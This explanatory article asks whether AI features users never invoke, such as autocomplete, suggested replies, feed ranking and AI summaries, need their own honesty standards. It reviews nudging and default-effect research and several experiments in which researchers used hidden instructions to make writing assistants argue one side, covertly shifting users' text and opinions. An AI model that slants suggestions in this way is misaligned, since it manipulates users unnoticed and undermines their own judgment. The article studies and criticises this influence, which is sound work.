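# Alignment standards for AI features that users never consciously invoke

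## What ambient AI features are and how they differ from a chat assistant

An ambient AI feature appears or acts without the user asking for it at that moment. Examples include the grey text that finishes a sentence in an email, the suggested replies under an incoming message, the order of posts in a social media feed, and the AI-written paragraph among search results. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, by contrast, does nothing until someone types a request. Deliberately asking an AI system for something is called invocation, and ambient features work wholly or partly without it.

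AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with the goals and values of the people they serve. AI companies have written honesty rules for chat assistants with a conversation in mind. The question is whether ambient features, which users never consciously invoke, need different requirements on honesty and influence. There is a decent case for a single standard, because the same family of models can power both kinds of feature. In Gmail, for example, Google's Gemini models both draft replies that nobody requested and answer users' questions. The case for different requirements is that someone who has asked for nothing, and perhaps noticed nothing, has little reason to be on guard.

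### Four kinds and their default settings

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, and companies set it differently even for nearly identical features. Writing suggestions are the clearest example. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, Gmail by default suggests the next words of an email and fits them to the way the user normally writes. A user who wants neither has to change two separate settings. Microsoft, by contrast, announced in *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook* that the equivalent feature in Word and several versions of Outlook would no longer start switched on. Office Watch fairly complained in *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* that the announcement's wording leaves it unclear whether anything changes for people who already have the software.

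Suggested replies are short, complete answers to a message. Gmail's version, an update of the older Smart Replies, began rolling out free to all users in January 2026, starting in the United States, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. Google says Gemini reads the incoming email and drafts a response in the user's own tone if a broader setting called "smart features" is on. HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026) reports that users can opt out. The new version of Outlook shows three possible replies to messages that need only a short response. Microsoft says users can turn these off by clearing a check box, which implies that they are on by default.

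Rankings set the order in which people see things. Facebook's system orders the feed automatically, and a user who wants the newest posts first has to click "Following", according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026. When Meta split the app into a ranked Home tab and a chronological Feeds tab in 2022, the app opened on Home by default, as Engadget's *Facebook's latest home feed focuses on recommended content* reported. TikTok (2023) says its app also opens on a recommended feed, "For You". X says its app reopens on whichever timeline the user last had open, so a user who chooses the chronological view will see it again the next time they open the app.

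Summaries are the ambient features that are hardest for users to refuse. Google's AI Overviews, short generated answers in search results, appear when Google's systems determine that they would be especially helpful. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature that users cannot turn off, though users can select a "Web" filter after each search to see only text links. Google is revising its search settings, but in October Corbett (2026) could still recommend only workarounds in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*. Sometimes someone else decides for the user. In November 2026, Google said that schools that do not turn on its AI tools for pupils will lose access to Google Search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026).

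### From trigger to acceptance

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built a writing assistant modeled on Smart Compose. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* describes how it works in enough detail to follow a single suggestion from start to finish.

1. **Trigger.** The writer stops typing for 750 milliseconds. The editor takes this as its cue and sends a request to a server.
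2. **Generation.** The server adds an instruction that the writer never sees and passes everything to a language model, in this case GPT-3, which continues the text. The hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media is good for society or, for other participants, why it is bad.
3. **Filtering.** Settings on the model make line breaks, lists and placeholders unlikely. The server then strips out the hidden instruction, so that only the continuation travels back.
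4. **Display.** About a second and a half after the pause began, grey text appears after the cursor. It arrives letter by letter, with random delays that imitate a person typing, and runs to at least two sentences.
5. **Acceptance or neglect.** The Tab key takes the suggestion one word at a time, and another key requests a fresh one. The writer can also ignore it. In Word, according to Microsoft's *Editor text predictions in Word*, typing on is enough to make a suggestion disappear.

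A writer who does not accept a suggestion may still have read it and been influenced by it. Researchers therefore distinguish the exposure effect, which comes from being shown a suggestion, from the use effect, which comes from accepting it.

A feed goes through much the same steps. Opening the app triggers the process. The candidates are existing posts, and Facebook removes those that its moderators or systems have flagged for breaking its rules. A lightweight model then picks roughly 500 of the most relevant, other models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system sorts them by a combined score. Scrolling past a post is like ignoring a suggestion, except that it affects later rankings. One of the signals Meta lists is how often a user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the last seven days.

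A slant is a consistent tendency of the output to favour one side of a question, intended or not. It can enter at almost any of these points.

Training data is the most familiar source of bias. Google warns Smart Compose users that models trained on billions of common phrases can also reflect human cognitive biases. Hidden instructions take the least effort, because anyone who can edit a product's instructions could add them in an afternoon. Jakesch and colleagues first found that when a writer argued firmly for one view, the model's suggestions followed that view. They then inserted a second hidden line just before the writer's latest sentence, telling the model which side to continue on. They also tried retraining the model on opinionated text, but that worked less consistently than the hidden lines.

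The objective matters more with rankings. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which covers posts from accounts the user does not follow, lists predictions of how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it or take a screenshot. If posts on one side of an argument hold attention better, that side will tend to rank higher, though nobody at Meta chose to favor it. Other preferences are deliberate. When X ranks replies, one factor is whether the author pays for X Premium.

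Placement can also influence users. Meta's models use a post's position in the feed to predict whether the user will scroll past it, which makes sense only if position affects attention. The decision to show a summary can be biased too. If, hypothetically, Google's systems rated summaries as helpful for searches about one party's policies but not another's, the parties would be treated unequally even if every summary were accurate. Reviewing only the summaries would not reveal this.

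### What a chat has that these features lack

In a chat, the user asks for something, knows that an AI system is answering, receives a statement, and can question it. Each kind of ambient feature lacks a different part of this exchange.

| Feature | Did the user ask? | Is it clear who is speaking? | Is there a statement? | Can the user question it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing suggestion | No, a pause in typing is enough | At first; once accepted, the words are the user's | Usually a fragment of the user's own | No, only accept, edit or ignore |
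| Suggested reply | No, a message arrived | To the sender, yes; the recipient sees an ordinary message | A draft of the user's own | No, only edit or ignore |
| Ranking | No, the user opened an app | Each post has an author; the order has no visible one | No | Only through controls such as "Show less" |
| Summary | For search results or an email thread, but not for a summary | Yes, if the user notices the label | Yes | In Google Search, through a follow-up chat |

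Summaries are the ambient feature most like chat. They contain claims that are true or false, so a rule against stating falsehoods applies to them with little difficulty. A reader can also tap "Show more" under an AI Overview, type a follow-up question, and continue in Google's conversational AI Mode.

Such a rule is much harder to apply to a ranking. An ordering of 500 posts asserts nothing, so it cannot be a lie, yet someone who reads only the top twenty could get a badly skewed idea of what their friends think. Writing suggestions raise a stranger difficulty. Suppose the grey text offers "has brought people closer together" after the words "social media", and the writer presses Tab. The claim now belongs to the writer, who may well believe it, and readers of the post have no reason to think of a language model. The suggestion is not dishonest on its own. Any slant would lie in how often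 the model offers that ending rather than a gloomier one across many thousands of writers, which no single writer can see. This seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that chat rules can simply carry over, because a rule about individual statements does not cover how often the model suggests them.

### Three kinds of unawareness

"The user doesn't notice" can mean that the user does not know AI is at work, does not know that its output has a slant, or does not know that it has changed what they wrote or thought. People often confuse these problems, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

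Participants in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues knew about the AI, because instructions for using the writing assistant were on the same page as the task. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", which tests awareness of the slant, and separately whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking, which tests awareness of the effect. They use the term "latent persuasion" for opinion change caused by a model that produces some views more often than others. The broader term "latent influence" covers any unnoticed change in what people write, think or choose.

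*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, suggests that people can know they are using an AI without noticing its influence. Researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with a deliberately one-sided assistant, replaying each session suggestion by suggestion. The writers had not noticed the assistant's influence, and they felt in full control because in principle they could always edit the text. An "AI-generated" label would have told them nothing new, since they already knew they were using an AI. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and a model instructed to take sides is an extreme case.

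### Degrees of invocation

Few products are purely ambient or purely invoked, and Gmail alone has features across most of the range. Its spam filter checks incoming mail automatically. A summary appears when someone opens an email with dozens of replies, though they only meant to read the email. Smart Compose suggests words as the user types, but adds them to the message only if the user accepts them. A suggested reply likewise becomes a draft only when the user taps it. Help Me Write is closer to the invoked end, since the user asks for a draft and describes what it should contain. At the far end, paying subscribers can ask questions about their inbox in ordinary language, which is effectively using a chat assistant.

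Features along this range differ in who starts the process and whether the output needs the user's consent to take effect. A feed needs neither a request nor consent, since its order has already taken effect by the time anyone sees it. Meta's *Introducing Home and Feeds on Facebook* (2022) describes a system that uses thousands of signals to produce that order, and users who object can only adjust the next one. Users who press a button to start a feature know that AI is involved, but they do not learn from this which way the output leans, so features near the invoked end may need some of the same scrutiny.

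### Experiments and effect sizes

According to Fortune (2026), Google has said that 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write took Gemini's suggestion. Some of them might have written much the same email unaided, so measuring the feature's influence requires knowing what they would have written without it.

A randomised experiment provides that comparison by randomly assigning people either to a group that gets the feature or to a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, typing speed and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a reliable difference afterwards must come from the feature.

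Say that 1,000 people write about social media, 500 with one-sided suggestions and 500 without, and then rate its value to society from 1 to 7. The control group averages 4.0 and the other group 4.3. Whether 0.3 is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, which the standard deviation measures; let it be 1.5 points. The effect size, written d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

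d = (4.3 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.2

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person in the suggestion group rates social media higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With 500 people in each group, luck alone would rarely produce a gap larger than 0.19 points, so a gap of 0.3 is probably real. With 50 in each, luck could easily produce a gap of half a point, so a 0.3-point gap would mean very little. Individuals probably wouldn't notice a shift of this size in their own opinion, but Gmail has three billion users, and a small average shift across even a fraction of them would involve a great many people.

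## Default options and the ethics of nudging

Behavioural scientists were studying influence that people seldom notice long before language models could complete sentences, and most of their best evidence concerns defaults. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the terms "choice architecture", which is the way options are arranged and presented, and "nudge", which is any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, calls this definition of a nudge canonical. Defaults are especially easy to miss because they take effect when a person does nothing.

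### Pensions and organ donors

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed its pension rule for new employees in 1998. Under the old rule, employees had to sign up for the 401(k), a tax-favoured savings plan run through the employer. Under the new rule, unless employees chose otherwise, the company enrolled them, paid 3% of their salary into the plan and put the money in a low-risk, low-return fund. Employees had the same options under both rules. After a similar time in the job, 37% of employees hired under the old rule were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired under the new one. The company did not assign employees to the rules at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but it is hard to think of one that would more than double participation.

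The same inertia also harmed some employees. Many new employees kept both the default 3% rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, they often missed part of the employer's matching contribution as a result. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) pointed out that the published article mentions simulations in which automatic enrolment could leave total savings lower after a few years than a plan that required an active decision.

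Organ donation is the other standard case. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were not donors unless they said so, and 42% agreed to donate. A second group learned that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% stayed donors. The rest had no default and had to choose, and 79% chose to donate. *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, found it troubling that the form of the question seemed to matter more than what people wanted.

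The result is less troubling than that, because people who had to decide for themselves chose donation about as often (79%) as people who were donors by default. In this experiment, the opt-in default was the one that pulled people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. The 3% savings rate probably did the same to some employees. Comparing a default with what people choose when they have to decide is a good way to tell whether it is helpful or harmful, although this works less well if many people have no settled preference.

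Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands where people had to opt in, and from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria where they had to opt out. The opt-out figures are easy to misread because they count everyone who never objected, including people who had never heard of the rule. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After controlling for education, religion and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%. Families can still object, and doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent. A later field review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

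### Why people stay with a default

Johnson and Goldstein proposed three reasons why defaults influence decisions about organ donation. First, switching takes effort, such as filling in a form or thinking about one's own death. Second, people may take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which researchers call endorsement. Third, people may judge the alternatives by comparing them with the default. Losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains, so giving up what one already seems to have can feel worse than never having had it.

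Effort cannot explain much of the default's effect in the online experiment, because changing the answer took one click. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) looked for the causes of default effects across 58 datasets in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Two trained coders rated how likely each default was to involve each cause. Effects were about 0.3 standard deviations larger for each point on the coders' scales for whether a default seemed to carry an endorsement or to represent the status quo, while effort made no measurable difference.

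Effort may still matter, because the coders were guessing at what participants were thinking, and few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary it. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

The setting that turns on sentence suggestions is a default, and so is an algorithmic feed that opens with the app. A suggested sentence is not strictly a default, because a writer who ignores it and keeps typing does not get it. Still, the causes of default effects could also influence the writer. Pressing Tab takes less effort than composing a sentence, and fluent grey text in a Google product could easily look like the normal thing to say. More speculatively, a writer who has just read a suggested ending may well use it as a reference point for judging their own.

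The influence of defaults may be a bigger problem when people decide quickly. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. Someone who is typing will often deal with a suggestion in a second or two.

### How large the effect is

Studies often become famous because their effects are large, so the pension study is a poor guide to the typical default. A better guide is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, somewhat above medium. In yes-or-no choices, about 27 percentage points more people ended up with an option when it was the default. The results varied enormously. In 46 comparisons, the effect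 was statistically significant in the expected direction, while ten found no significant effect and two found a significant effect the other way.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, including reminders, labels and defaults. It reported an average effect size of d = 0.45 (later corrected to 0.43), and 0.62 for defaults alone.

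These averages will exaggerate the effect of nudging if researchers publish studies of the nudges that worked but not of those that failed. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if the small published studies report much larger effects than the big ones, some failures are probably missing.

Mertens and colleagues saw this pattern and judged the publication bias to be moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it was severe. They combined several statistical models of how the bias might operate, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. This reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other methods to the same data and also got an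 average close to zero.

| Analysis | Nudges covered | Average d, uncorrected | Average d, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Mertens and colleagues | All kinds | 0.43 | 0.31 if bias is moderate, 0.08 if severe |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All kinds, same data | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues | All kinds, same data | 0.43 | 0.04 |
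| Maier and colleagues | "Structure" nudges, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43 |

The effect of defaults probably survives the correction, but neither reply tested defaults separately. Maier and colleagues grouped them with other changes to how options are organised. For that group, the evidence was almost evenly balanced between some average effect and none. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. For nudges that only provide information, the evidence was more than ten to one against any average effect in both analyses.

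Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they relied on Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it is not independent support. Jachimowicz and colleagues had estimated what the missing studies would have found. Their estimate suggested larger effects than average, which is why the corrected figure in the table is higher, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results differ as much as these do. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* offers some support from a narrower field. It summarises a study of 78 nudges in places that serve food, in which the 12 defaults were the only type that worked.

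Defaults do seem to change choices, but it isn't safe to expect an effect of 0.68 from a new one. Dung describes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the results of all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. The average effect, including the failures, was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic papers. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop across 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods, from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

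Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrections that reduce the average effect of nudging to nearly zero, because they assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Only about 9% of the published estimates are negative, so this assumption implies that researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot.

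Replication Index also calculates that positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the upper half of any spread centred on zero has a positive average. But the objection about variety is right. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also criticised averaging such different interventions. Google would have to measure how much its own writing suggestions influence people, because it can't infer that from a pooled figure.

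### Telling people that a default is meant to steer them

Defaults can influence people who have been told about them, which suggests that they don't work only by going unnoticed. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), using hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. They told some participants about the default before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default continued to influence choices in both groups.

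Later experiments have mostly had the same result. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, 88% of them concerning defaults. People were, if anything, more likely to go along with a nudge when the researchers disclosed it. This may be because a disclosure can sound like a recommendation, and defaults work partly because people take them as recommendations.

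The evidence that disclosure makes nudges stronger is weak. Few of the studies included a group with no nudge, and when Bruns and colleagues looked only at those that did, they found no significant effect of disclosure in either direction. Nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, often with little at stake. It is safer to conclude that disclosure does not usually make a default much weaker.

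These findings complicate the arguments both for and against labels. A company can't easily refuse to disclose a nudge on the grounds that disclosure would make it ineffective. But a notice may do little for people who would rather not be steered. Warning users about slanted autocomplete is also harder, because the company may not know which way its model's suggestions are slanted, whereas the researchers in these experiments knew what the default was for and could say so.

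*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge is disclosed. Perhaps many people read the disclosure, find that they like the default anyway, and keep it. That would be harmless for a donor card, but it is less reassuring for opinions that a person has not yet formed.

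### The ethical arguments

Thaler and Sunstein's main defence of nudging in *Nudge* (2008) is that some choice architecture is inevitable. An employer has to do something about the employee who never returns the pension form, so it may as well do what is likely to help. They also adopt John Rawls's publicity principle, which says that a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens.

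Defaults can sometimes be avoided, which weakens the defence that nudging is inevitable. An employer can require new staff to choose for themselves, though this has drawbacks: when Virginia required a decision about organ donation, about 24% of the first million people asked said they were undecided. Avoiding a default is even simpler for a suggested sentence, because the software can leave the space after the cursor empty. The defence is somewhat stronger once a company has decided to offer suggestions, because any model will produce some endings more often than others.

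In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accepted that something must always shape a choice but objected to deliberately exploiting flaws in people's reasoning. Unlike an argument, a nudge that relies on inertia bypasses a person's judgment, so the choice partly reflects the designer's tactics, even if every option remains open.

Defenders of defaults can reasonably point to the evidence on endorsement. Defaults appear to work better when people read them as advice, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well when people distrusted whoever had set them. Taking advice from someone trustworthy is an ordinary way to decide. But a suggested sentence may have no advice behind it. An employer has presumably thought about which savings rate to set, while a model can suggest that social media brings people together without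 anyone at Google having considered whether it does.

Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), asked how visible a nudge has to be. A cafeteria might put up a notice saying that it sometimes arranges food to encourage healthy eating, but a customer could read the notice and still not realise that it explains why the apples are at eye level. Bovens therefore thought a general announcement was not enough, and that a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge as it happens. He also suspected that nudges "work best in the dark" (quoted by Bruns and colleagues).

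The disclosure experiments count against that suspicion, and Bruns and colleagues quote a 2023 review in which Patrik Michaelsen and Sunstein consider it falsified for defaults. The moral requirement still applies, but these findings make it easier to meet. A more practical objection is that almost nobody is watchful all day, so nearly everyone may still miss a nudge that they could detect in principle.

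In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. They treat covertness as its defining feature. Digital products worry them partly because people stop paying attention to tools they use constantly.

If manipulation is defined as hidden, intentional influence, the guilt trip is a counterexample, because it can be manipulative even when the victim sees what is happening. For AI features, the condition about intention matters more. If a model that suggests text acquired its slant from training data, then under this definition nobody is manipulating the writer, yet the effect on the text could be the same as if the company had planned it. A company that has measured the slant and left it in place has a much weaker excuse. A standard for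 ambient features should therefore probably cover effects as well as intentions.

In *'Hypernudge'* (2017), Karen Yeung worries about nudges that software adapts to each person and keeps adjusting as it learns from their responses. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same shelf, but users of a personalised system see different things and cannot easily compare them. But treating everyone alike also does harm. A rate adjusted to age and salary might have suited many of the employees stuck at 3% better. Personalisation is most worrying when the system pursues something other than the user's interests, such as time spent in an app. Even benign personalisation has a drawback in writing tools, because suggestions that imitate a person's style are harder to recognise as someone else's words.

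Dung argues that a nudge becomes harder to justify if it turns out to be less effective, because its benefits shrink while an objection to its lack of transparency remains just as strong. He mainly discusses governments that nudge people for their own good. A company that nudges people for commercial reasons starts with a weaker justification.

### Four tests for a suggested sentence

These arguments yield four tests: an influence should be easy to resist, detectable, publicly defensible and in the person's own interest. The tests apply to the earlier example of the writer who types "social media" and sees the grey words "has brought people closer together".

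As Dung notes, Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to be "easy and cheap" to avoid. Users can easily reject the suggestion, but they can't easily avoid seeing it. The feature therefore needs an off switch that people can find while writing, and Gmail's two separate settings are a poor substitute for one.

Grey text lets writers see an autocomplete suggestion, but not whether the feature's suggestions are slanted. A slant shows only in how often the feature offers flattering and unflattering endings across many writers. The feature can therefore meet Bovens's requirement that a nudge be detectable only if the company publishes these counts for contested subjects or lets outsiders test the feature.

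One test of a default is whether the company could defend it publicly. Suppose a company had to announce that its assistant usually finishes sentences about social media on a positive note. If a hidden instruction were the cause, the announcement would be a scandal. If training data were the cause, the company could reasonably say that the model reflects how people write, but it would still have to explain why it had not corrected the slant. A company that has never checked for a slant should not pass the test merely because it knows of nothing to defend.

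**In the person's own interest.** The writer benefits from saving a few keystrokes but may not benefit from the opinion, just as employees could benefit from joining the pension plan without benefiting from staying at 3%. The best comparison is with people who write without suggestions, like the group with no default in Johnson and Goldstein's study. If, say, 50% of them wrote favourably about social media, compared with 65% of people who saw suggestions, it would be hard to say whose interest the extra 15 points served.

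A suggestion to end an email with "Kind regards" would pass all four tests with almost no effort. It would make sense to demand much more of suggestions about politics, health or other people than of those that only save typing.

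## Writing suggestions that favour one side

Jakesch and colleagues compared people who wrote with one-sided suggestions to people who wrote with none. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write unaided, 508 to write with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, and 491 to write with one whose suggestions were critical of it.

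### Effects on the text and on opinions

Another 500 people labelled each sentence in the posts as saying that social media is good, bad, both or neither. In the control group, 38% of sentences were critical and 28% were favourable. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally gives ratios of odds, not of percentages. If these are odds ratios, the share of favourable sentences still rose substantially, from 28% to roughly 44%, but did not double to 56%.

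Haste explains only part of the shift in people's posts. The pay was the same however long they took, so some may have pressed Tab to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants moved posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. For the slower writers, that is still an effect size of 0.34. People also took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the model. They wrote 63% entirely by themselves, and most of the rest began with their own words and ended with the model's. About one person in four accepted no suggestions.

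The writers' opinions changed less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant. The effect on opinions was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, while the effect on the posts was about 0.5. Anyone reading the posts would therefore have overestimated how far the writers' opinions had shifted.

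Few people noticed the slant. Among those who shared the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. The question's wording is a weakness, because someone can find a one-sided suggestion reasonable.

The answers about influence are harder to interpret. About 34% of people who agreed with the assistant, and 20% of those who didn't, said it had inspired or changed their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that most people were unaware of the effect. But a rise from 35% to 45% could come from one person in ten changing their survey answer, so most of those who reported no change of opinion may have been right. There is better evidence that people missed the effect on their writing, because that effect was much larger.

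The researchers waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before starting, because people who have stated a view tend to stick to it. The assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The division into people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant depends on these recollections, but the main result does not, because it compares randomly assigned groups.

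### The death penalty, fracking and school tests

Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it, so their result might not have applied to politics. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, four of them from the earlier team, published a follow-up in *Science Advances*. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

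*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones.

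People with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, which suggests that seeing the suggestions was enough to influence people. Suggested replies, by contrast, seem to influence people only when they use them.

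People chose whether to accept suggestions, so the comparison between those who accepted none and the control group is not fully random. This probably strengthens the result, though. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started out further from the model's position than the control group did, and still ended up closer to it.

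Unlike the 2023 study, the second experiment recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Each of the 1,097 people then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the subject. The views of people who used it shifted towards the model's position, while the control group's views did not shift.

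The suggestions plainly favoured one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of someone who typed "In my view", which the assistant suggested continuing with the argument that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

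Mor Naaman, a Cornell University information scientist who worked on both papers, told Science News that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. That may be true of a close election, but the experiments measured survey answers, not votes. A half-point shift may also not change the vote of someone who already had a strong preference.

### Reading before thinking

Bhat and colleagues looked more closely at what happens while people write with suggestions, by interviewing 19 writers and analysing logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because the logs come from that experiment, they could use them to explain its result in more detail but not to replicate it.

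Psychologists usually describe a writer as searching memory for something to say, putting it into words and then judging the result. The people interviewed began this way. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another of a spouse who had lost friends in political arguments online. Then a suggestion appeared in grey text, often before they had finished the thought. One of them said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

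Most writers then decided whether to keep the suggestion by asking themselves whether they agreed with it, and mild agreement was enough. They accepted polished sentences more readily, and some took good prose as a sign of expertise. One writer at first read each suggestion in full, came to trust the assistant after about four sentences, and from then on pressed Tab without reading to the end. Writers often made an accepted suggestion their own by trimming it, changing a few words or adding an example from their lives, but they usually kept the model's point.

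One writer had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health could all be accurate, so a rule against falsehoods would allow them all, even though leaving out suggestions about benefits made the set biased.

In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Reading the suggestions took up much of the time they could have saved. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds per session, and Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 of those seconds evaluating them.

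Suggestions also influenced what people typed for themselves. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction and keeping up with the news. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had almost four times the odds of writing about it. When the researchers counted only words that the writers had typed, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

Some of that link must run in the other direction, because the model continues whatever is on the page. A writer who has already started on cyberbullying will see more suggestions about it. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and friends. Both groups covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone.

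The writers felt in control because they could edit, but *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) suggests that people seldom do. In its main study, AI models wrote paragraphs expressing the political opinions of 1,501 British adults, who then had to edit any paragraph that did not match their view. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were minor. Some paragraphs may have needed no editing, since each model worked from the person's own rating, notes or draft. But a company should not rely on users to correct a slant they have not noticed.

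### Why opinions might follow the text

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause. There are four main candidates, and more than one could apply.

The simplest explanation for the shift in attitudes is that people learned something from the suggestions. One of the writers interviewed said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without them. But new information should work about as well in a list, and the list had a weaker effect. An earlier abstract of the same research, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes only that information does not fully explain the influence. That caution is sensible because the two groups may not have read the arguments equally carefully, as a list is easy to skim and grey text at the cursor is hard to ignore. In the 2023 data,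 posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, which also counts against gradual persuasion by argument.

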